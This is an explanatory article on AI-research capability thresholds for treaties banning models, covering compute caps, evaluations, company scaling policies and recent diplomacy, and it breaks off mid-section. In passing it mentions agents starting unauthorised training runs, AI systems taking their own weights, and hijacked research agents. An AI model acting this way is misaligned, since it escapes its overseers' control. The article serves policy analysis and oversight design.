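# AI research capability evaluations as treaty thresholds for prohibited models

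## What a treaty threshold on AI research ability would have to do

A treaty threshold on AI research ability is a proposed legal limit on how much of the work of designing, building and improving AI systems a model can do itself. States that joined such a treaty would prohibit models above the limit, whoever built them. No existing treaty contains such a limit. The idea is motivated more by the worry that an AI system could help build a better system, which could then help build an even better one, than by any single harmful thing a system might do, such as writing malware.

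A prohibition needs a way to identify the models it covers. The obvious candidate is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do rather than what it usually does. Companies and outside testers already run such tests, but using one to decide whether a model may legally exist demands much more of the test.

### How developers make and improve a model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets the weights by having the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a smaller set of chosen examples or tasks. It can teach a raw text predictor to follow instructions, or make a general model better at a skill such as programming. It usually costs far less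 than the main training run, and a developer can repeat it months later.

Engineers count the arithmetic of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can calculate this figure before training starts, but it measures effort, and two models with the same figure can differ a good deal in what they can do.

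Changing a model's scaffold (or harness), the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, can also change its test results a great deal without changing its weights. A bare model answers a question, while the same model in a scaffold can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again for hours.

One way to express those results is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of eight hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a working day, though the model might need only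 twenty minutes.

### What AI research consists of, and why single it out

*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". In practice, the work is a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to how a model learns, and someone writes the code. An experiment trains one small model with the change and one without it. Someone then analyses the results and judges whether the gain is real and whether it would survive in a model a thousand times larger. Often the answer is no, and the loop starts again with another idea.

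A model can be superb at one part of this loop without speeding up the whole very much. If coding takes 40% of a team's time and a model cuts that to nothing, the team still needs 60% of the time it needed before, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The experiments take as long as they did before. Reports about AI-written code are therefore weak evidence that research is much faster. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, note that several leading developers report that AI generates most of their new code, but find it unclear how much AI is speeding up the research. Developers do not systematically report how much of the work they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

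The case for singling out AI research ability is that models with it could speed up the development of their successors. If the first generation takes twelve months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the second arrives six months after the first, the third three months later, and the fourth six weeks after that. Four generations then take 22.5 months instead of 48. The last three all arrive within eleven months of the first, so an inspectorate that reviewed models once a year would be far too late.

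More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, the signatories fear that AI could improve so quickly that people would no longer be able to understand or control the systems it produces. They want the means of slowing down to exist before anyone needs them, but they did not ask for a pause.

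However, the halving in the example is an assumption and may be wrong. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or experiments could need computing power that better ideas cannot replace. Experts at the July 2025 workshop behind CSET's report reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Their forecasts followed from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle the disagreement, and an extreme acceleration could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If states wait for proof, they might get it too late to use it, but if they act now, they would be setting a limit for a process that specialists cannot yet describe with confidence.

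How much of the loop a model handles matters too, and three degrees are worth keeping apart:

- **Assistance.** A person does the research, and the model writes a function, summarises a paper or checks a calculation.
- **Automation under human direction.** People choose the question and judge the answer, while the model carries out the project in between.
- **Full automation.** The model chooses the questions, runs the experiments and designs its successor, and people at most look on.

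Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, so every publicly known system falls short of full automation. This may not hold for undisclosed systems, because developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them, as CSET points out.

A treaty that prohibited AI assistance with research would prohibit ordinary programming tools. CSET counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation, a definition that suits a survey of the field but is far too broad for a treaty. The proposals discussed here target models that can do the work largely by themselves, so their threshold has to fall somewhere between human-directed and full automation, where there is no natural boundary. The threshold also can't depend only on how a company uses its model, because a model used as an assistant may be able to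 run the whole project, and a limit on ability has to cover that model too.

### The five parts of a legal trigger

A threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a legal duty or prohibition applies. A trigger is the finding that a model has reached that level, which puts the legal consequence into effect. A working trigger needs five parts: a quantity, a test, a level, a body that finds the level reached, and a consequence. Here is an invented clause that has them all:

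*No party shall allow anyone to operate a model whose ability at AI research, on the agreed set of tasks, reaches a 50% time horizon of 160 hours. When the inspectorate finds that a model has reached this level, the party shall shut the model down and secure its weights within seven days.*

The 160 hours stand for about a month of one person's work. The figure is only for illustration. Each part of the clause closes off a different escape:

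| Part | In the invented clause | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Ability at AI research, expressed as a time horizon | Nobody can tell whether a brilliant programmer with no research ideas falls under the ban |
| Test | The agreed set of tasks | Each party chooses tasks that its own models happen to fail |
| Level | 160 hours | Every score is open to argument, and the argument outlasts the model |
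| Body | The inspectorate | Each government clears its own companies, and its rivals do not believe it |
| Consequence | Shutdown and secured weights within seven days | The finding makes the news and changes nothing |

Drafters could quickly set the level and the deadline if they had the political will. It is harder to choose a test that measures what the parties care about, which is how much a model could contribute to AI research in the real world. Inspectors have a score on a set of tasks, and the threshold's usefulness depends on how closely that score tracks the model's real-world ability.

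The choice of body is also difficult because the parties to an AI treaty would be rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Scher and Thiergart write that a state evaluating another's model has to be sure that it is testing the right model, that the process is secure for both sides, and that the test is effective. Engineers can work on the first two with secure hardware, but the third depends on the science of evaluation, which Scher and Thiergart judged to be still in its early stages.

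### Two ways of getting it wrong

Any test with a pass mark can err in two directions. In a false clearance, inspectors certify that a model is below the threshold although it is above it. Under the invented clause, this would happen if a model with a true horizon of 200 hours scored 120, perhaps because inspectors gave it a poor scaffold. In a false alarm, they refuse to certify a model that is below the threshold. This could happen if a model with a true horizon of 120 hours scored 200, perhaps because the test tasks had leaked into its training data.

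After a false clearance, the developer can sell or use the model, but the danger extends to the public everywhere, including in countries with no AI industry. The other parties to the treaty are also at a disadvantage, since they held back their own models while a rival's was cleared. The damage may be permanent, because a state that withdraws a certificate cannot easily recall copies of the weights or the better model that the first one helped to build.

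A false alarm hurts the developer, which has paid for a training run it cannot use, as well as its home state and everyone who would have benefited from the model. The public abroad barely notices, and a rival may gain. Governments therefore have a motive to press for strict readings of other countries' test results. Enough false alarms would threaten the treaty, because a state that keeps losing harmless models to the ban has good reason to withdraw.

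Stricter pass marks reduce false clearances but increase false alarms, so the right strictness depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other. If the parties consider a false clearance nine times as bad as a false alarm, and count no other harms, they should refuse a certificate whenever the chance that the model is above the line exceeds one in ten. If they consider it ninety-nine times as bad, the cut-off is one in a hundred. Governments would have to negotiate this ratio because no evaluation can determine it, and those with large AI companies will start from a different number than those without.

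### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to discuss capability thresholds but have not set any. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

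The leaders' statement is only a sketch of the five parts of a trigger. The quantity is "capability", but the leaders don't specify which kind. They want testing but specify neither a test nor a level. The body is an institution for UN members to explore, and the consequence is a meeting. The statement is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains, and governments would have to negotiate the technical thresholds separately. However, heads of government did sign a text that includes the word "thresholds".

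The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. Nine more countries joined soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which does not name them. The United States and China were still absent in late October. By then the leaders had held a virtual meeting on a more modest step, reporting AI incidents and near misses as aviation does, and Singapore's prime minister had suggested starting with a pilot programme.

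On 9 November, France led a second declaration, which appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as a backer. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. This declaration is also non-binding, and again neither the United States nor China signed.

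The US and China, the two governments that matter most, are talking to each other instead. After their September summit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods would be a useful start on one of the five parts.

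The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced less than that. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule would govern how armed forces use a model but would not limit the model's ability. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nothing announced in Shenzhen came close to the clear and verifiable limits on AI that the campaign *red lines* had urged governments to agree on by the end of 2026.

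All five parts are still open. The first is the quantity, on which advocates of a limit hold three views. Some would prohibit any model that reaches a set level of ability on tests of AI research. Others would limit the FLOP used to train a model, as draft treaties with compute caps do, and keep evaluations out of the prohibition. A third group would track acceleration, the current rate of AI capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period, and act when that ratio gets too high.

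## The case for setting the limit at measured ability

Supporters of an ability limit argue that a model that can run the whole research loop is dangerous because of what it can do, so lawmakers should prohibit that ability directly. The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough indicator of its ability, and it becomes less reliable every year. A limit on ability would apply equally whether a developer reached it with a huge training run or by fine-tuning somebody else's weights.

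A company that trains a person to do AI research gets one researcher, but a company that trains a model to do it can run as many copies as its computers allow. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research guesses that the top human researchers behind the biggest advances number only in the "double digits". A company with an equally good model could run thousands or millions of copies. On this argument, the big step is from a model that can't do the work to one that can, because the company can then add researchers by buying chips and electricity.

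Supporters can also argue that the ability to do AI research leads to other dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields where automated research could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic tests only for AI research, because that work suits current models and is easier to assess than the other fields, and because Anthropic thinks fast progress in AI alone could bring on the other threats very quickly. Treaty drafters who accept this reasoning could set one ability limit instead of a long list of them.

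### Why a fixed compute cap would weaken

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from each FLOP of training. It rises when researchers find better model designs, cleaner training text or faster ways for models to learn. If it rises threefold in a year, a developer who needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model today will need only 10²⁴ FLOP to train an equally capable one next year.

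Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties never change the cap. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap produces a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ × *gᵗ* FLOP would have produced when the treaty began. After three years, that equivalent is 10²⁴ × 27, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if efficiency grows 3x a year, and 10²⁴ × 216, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if it grows 6x a year. Even if every developer obeys the cap, their models will be as capable as if the parties had raised it 27-fold or 216-fold.

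Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Gain per year | What the estimate measures | What a 10²⁴ cap is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| About 3x | The fall in compute needed to predict text equally well | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| About 6x | The fall in compute needed for the same results across many tests of ability | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 16–60x | The fall in compute needed to catch up with an ability level that leading models have already reached | 4.1 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

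The 3x figure is the most cautious because it is based on text prediction, the goal of the main training run, and so misses most of the gains from later fine-tuning. Tests of ability pick up those gains, but they can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it on similar questions. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know that the level is possible and can train a small model on a large one's answers. A company that wants a cheap copy of an existing model may therefore see something like the 16–60x rate, but a company trying to build the first automated researcher has no existing model to copy.

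The example also assumes that efficiency would keep rising at the old rate under a cap. A cap could slow that progress, because researchers find many improvements by running experiments, and some improvements may help mainly in very large training runs. The size of this effect is uncertain, but even at half the usual progress, efficiency would rise about 1.7x a year, roughly the square root of the usual 3x. After three years, a training run at the cap would then match one about five times as large when the cap was set.

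The parties could lower the cap every year to compensate, but they would need to know by how much. Over three years, a rate of 60x a year compounds to 8,000 times as much as a rate of 3x. Supporters of an ability limit prefer to measure what models can do, so that the parties don't have to guess the rate.

However, efficiency gains also make an ability limit harder to enforce. If a prohibited model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years if efficiency improves 3x a year, and 4.6 × 10²³ if it improves 6x a year. Many more companies will then be able to afford to train one, and inspectors will have to find and test their models too. Efficiency gains are therefore a strong argument against a fixed compute cap, but a much weaker one for ignoring compute altogether.

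### From the Beijing statement to two thresholds

Scientists proposed a limit of this kind before governments did. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, set out red lines for AI in a statement from Beijing. The scientists included winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) summarises one red line as a rule that AI systems must not be able to improve themselves, or one another, unless people explicitly approve and help.

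Clymer and colleagues describe the rule against unaided self-improvement both as a limit on what a system is "able" to do and as a limit on what it should be "allowed" to do. If a treaty says no system may be able to improve itself unaided, a company breaks the rule by having such a model, even if the company never uses it for research. If the treaty says no system is allowed to, the company can keep the model as long as a person approves each improvement. This second rule is not purely an ability limit because it also needs a standard for approval. Without one, a manager could explicitly approve a thousand changes a day without reviewing any of them. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

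Twenty people from academia, industry, civil society and government policy met for a two-day workshop to make the idea more precise. The paper has thirteen authors, including researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and at Western institutes such as Mila in Montreal. The workshop participants reached general agreement on two thresholds.

AI systems cross the first threshold when they "automate most internal research and engineering" at a company. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where the company would lose more productivity if it stopped using AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in its software research than if it laid off half of its engineers and researchers.

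This definition is clever because it measures human and AI labour in the same unit, but it can give odd results. Suppose that laying off half the staff would cut a company's output by only 30%, because the remaining people would keep the best projects and each remaining experiment would have more computing power. The agents would then cross the threshold if losing them would cut output by more than 30%, which few people would call automating most of the work. Nobody can run the comparison in practice, because no company will lay off half its researchers for a test. The result also depends on how the company uses its agents, so a very able but unused model does not count.

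The second threshold is about danger. Agents cross it if they can rapidly improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, with little compute and little human help. Clymer and colleagues explain each of these terms:

- "Rapidly" means, for example, within one year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or to cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths.
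- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time.
- "Little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The definition of "little" compute is generous. If the leading training runs use 10²⁶ FLOP, the agents could use almost 10²⁸ and still qualify. The clause on human help shows why the group worries about stolen models, because a thief with the weights of such a system would no longer need a team of talented researchers to build something more dangerous. A limit based on what the weights can do fits this worry well. Clymer and colleagues stress that the mechanism is speculative and that systems might never cross this threshold.

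Before crossing the first threshold, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and checked for safety, even when agents do much of this work. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Before crossing the second, they should be ready to quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security strong enough to stop even well-funded thieves and the AI systems themselves from taking the weights. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of these practices need more than two years of preparation.

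To know when the first threshold is near, developers should track how much code agents write without help, whether agents can complete tasks that take a human researcher weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. For the second, they could also run controlled trials of how much agents help employees and track the pace of improvement on tests of dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues set no specific metric for the second threshold because they think predicting a large jump in ability takes many kinds of evidence, which are hard to specify in advance.

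The group calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and never meant them to work as law. None of its duties prohibits a model. Treaty drafters could borrow the description of the danger, but they would still have to choose a test and a body to run it.

### The model or the whole system

A treaty also has to specify what inspectors are testing. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, covers the loop in which each AI system helps to build a better one. The institute expects this loop to develop gradually, through gains in models, their tools and the software that connects many agents, rather than through a single breakthrough. It finds broad agreement that the risk is serious, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

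In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's research on AI security, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations would apply to a model together with its setup. The same weights could do far more AI research as a thousand agents with access to a data centre and permission to start training runs than in a chat window.

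Regulators can put stronger safeguards on certain configurations of a model and leave its harmless uses alone. But a prohibition on the model itself has to cover the most capable configuration anyone could reasonably build, because anyone with the weights can add tools later. This makes the prohibition stricter, and it requires inspectors to have a good idea of what a determined developer could build around the model.

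Some people who take the danger seriously would regulate what companies do with AI rather than how capable it is, though they disagree about how much to restrict. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws that keep humans in real control of AI development, but worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as harmful. Brakel (2026) is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on AI. His *We must pressure AI companies* asks countries to press companies to limit the "use" of recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe.

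Supporters of an ability limit argue, with good reason, that under a rule on conduct a company could go from supervised to unsupervised research in an afternoon without training anything new, and inspectors would have to watch its internal work constantly to notice. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents already have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one could influence the development of later models. A ban on the ability would deal with these cases in advance, but it would also rule out useful models that people keep under control, which a rule on conduct would allow.

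### The thresholds companies set for themselves

Several AI companies already have ability thresholds in their safety policies. Most of these thresholds describe a worker or group of workers whose job the model could do.

Until February 2026, the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the ability to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. "Remote-only" means work a person can do through a computer. In March 2025, Anthropic separated this threshold from a higher one about dramatic acceleration. If a model crossed the entry-level threshold, the company had to describe the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

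The line soon became difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy. It gave a different reason for the change, which was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on.

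In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, the ability test is whether Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $500 million a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $2.5 billion would qualify. Anthropic can also meet the threshold through a separate test of how fast AI is progressing. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but it relied on this speed test and on what it expected from future models.

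The ability test thus changed from the work of one junior employee to that of the entire research staff. The consequence of meeting the test also changed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a list of ability levels, each with safeguards that Anthropic required of itself, and a commitment to pause if those safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It commits to delaying development until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it clearly leads its competitors.

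The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High for self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant, relative to 2024. A higher level, Critical, covers fully automated AI research. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in another field, cybersecurity.

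Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has one level for models that substantially speed up AI progress and another for models that replace researchers. A model reaches the second level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Threshold | What the model has to match | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | One entry-level researcher who works remotely | None |
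| OpenAI, High level, April 2025 | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Any Google team that works on improving AI | Roughly the cost of the team |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All of the company's research scientists and engineers | Up to five times the cost of the staff |

These thresholds are far apart. A model might do everything a new recruit does and still be unable to decide which projects a large company should pursue. OpenAI's High level describes how much researchers benefit from a model and does not require the model to replace anyone, so there is no simple way to convert between it and the other three.

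The companies also measure models against their own employees, which is natural for an internal policy but awkward for a treaty. Two companies with identical models could get different results because one has better researchers. A company could even bring a model back under the limit by hiring people whose work the model can't do. Parties to a treaty would need a common reference group, such as researchers with a stated amount of experience working on an agreed set of projects.

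### Why the thresholds have few numbers

Critics say thresholds like these are too vague to hold anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

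Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. They concluded that the policies work better for a company's own learning than for letting outsiders hold it to account. The scores cover all the catastrophic risks in the policies, so they don't show how well any company measures AI research ability. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite, and the reviewers concede that low marks may be natural in such a young field. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still have scored 54%, three times the median.

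Other critics focus on individual policies. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how to recognise the "superhuman research-scientist" it uses to describe the Critical level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observes that the new policy rests on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change it at any time. Outsiders must therefore trust the company.

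This vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but could say only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If friendly experts with that much access can't settle the question, rival governments are unlikely to.

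Anthropic leaves the numbers out because, it writes, AI is developing too rapidly for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a convincing case for safety. It accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as convincing, so it thinks third parties should eventually judge these cases for all leading developers, with different countries using similar standards of evidence. It also suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

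Anthropic's first year with a safety policy gives some reason for caution about writing specific test tasks into a treaty. The original policy specified a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, along with placeholder tasks for testing it. Within a year, the company had replaced the tasks with ones it considered a stronger test, although the policy's wording arguably required an amendment first. A company can fix such a problem in a few weeks. If a treaty specified the tasks, every improvement might need the consent of governments whose own models had just failed the test or were about to fail it.

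The original purpose of these policies also made precision less important. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, describes the aim as giving companies a strong incentive to prepare. A company that had announced that a level of ability would be unsafe without certain safeguards would be embarrassed to reach that level without them. A vague line can be enough for this purpose because the company mostly has to persuade its own staff and the public, whereas a ban has to withstand challenges from a developer that could lose a very expensive model and from a government that wants to help that developer.

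Drafters would need less precision if exceeding the threshold had a lighter legal consequence. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if slowing AI development becomes necessary, governments should first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Governments would then give any company that exceeds one incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company wrongly found to have exceeded a threshold would lose some research time, rather than the whole model as it would under a prohibition.

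## The case for limiting compute and keeping evaluations out of the prohibition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of a compute ban. Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks). Readers who think catastrophe unlikely can still accept the argument for limiting compute, because it depends mostly on what inspectors can know and when.

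### What the 2025 draft prohibits

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Post-training, here meaning further training of an existing model, has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP, which also covers models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody can recall the many whose weights were published, but the parties can still prohibit large modifications to them. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps all three thresholds.

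Before a monitored run starts, the developer has to submit its code, give access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, a joint technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related MIRI text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same FLOP levels but is easier on developers, because a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days.

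The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors never have to prove that a run above the limit would have produced a dangerous model. Disputes would be about how much compute a run used rather than whether a model meets the definition.

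The draft's compute limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would prohibit new models of a kind people already use every day. Scher and colleagues chose this level because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 2025 methods to be safe, and they also want a buffer against gains in algorithmic efficiency.

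The monitoring level is based on what small groups can do with the hardware they own. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft requires larger clusters to be in declared facilities, so a university lab could train modest models on its own chips but could not practically train one large enough to be banned.

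The draft allows many false alarms to avoid a single false clearance. It softens this by letting the technical body approve exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The head of the technical body can change the levels immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the body's governing council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. An emergency cut could therefore lapse if either objected, and a state whose companies had just found a more efficient way to train would have a good reason to object.

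Evaluations mostly help the parties decide where to set the compute limits. The technical body may test models that developers trained within those limits. If a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP did as well on research tasks as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, the body would have a strong reason to lower the cap. If it underestimated the new model, the cap would stay too high for everyone, which would be a serious error. But no developer could use a low score to get approval for a general-purpose model above the cap. Evaluations do decide some individual cases, because a worrying result can stop a monitored run, but they can only add restrictions.

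### Two other drafts

Two years earlier, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had proposed a similar ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Their cap is also 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulation begins at 10²¹. Developers of models between those levels would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The parties would review the cap at least once a year. However, this draft prohibits possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them, so states would have to give up any they already have.

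Miotti and Wasil call compute a proxy for capabilities. Besides limiting compute, they would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute is used. This ban is a capability limit, so it would need a test. They define human-level AI by its performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", but they don't specify the tasks or a passing score.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that gives evaluations much more power. Compute is an "initial filter" for choosing which models to audit. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would then test these models at intervals during development, and states would pause any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The proposal gives no FLOP figure. Other proposals reviewed in the paper set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so experts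 who agree on using compute as the measure can still differ by a factor of 10,000 on where to set the threshold.

| Draft | What compute decides | What evaluations decide | Who can change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval and monitoring from 10²² | Whether to revise the levels or pause a monitored run | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
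| Miotti and Wasil | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation from 10²¹ | Whether a developer between the levels has adequate safeguards | The parties at a yearly conference, later an agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Which models need an audit | Whether development may continue | AI safety institutes |

The conditional treaty would allow a very large model that passed its audits, while MIRI's draft would prohibit the same model without testing it. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the science of evaluations is immature, and cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They would therefore add audits of security and management, and let the institutes demand a structured safety argument from the developer.

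### The argument from timing

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 50,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, so the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Over 100 days, this comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors can do this calculation from the plan and refuse permission before training begins. If the company starts anyway, it will pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 14 hours, and inspectors who monitor the chips can track the total during the run.

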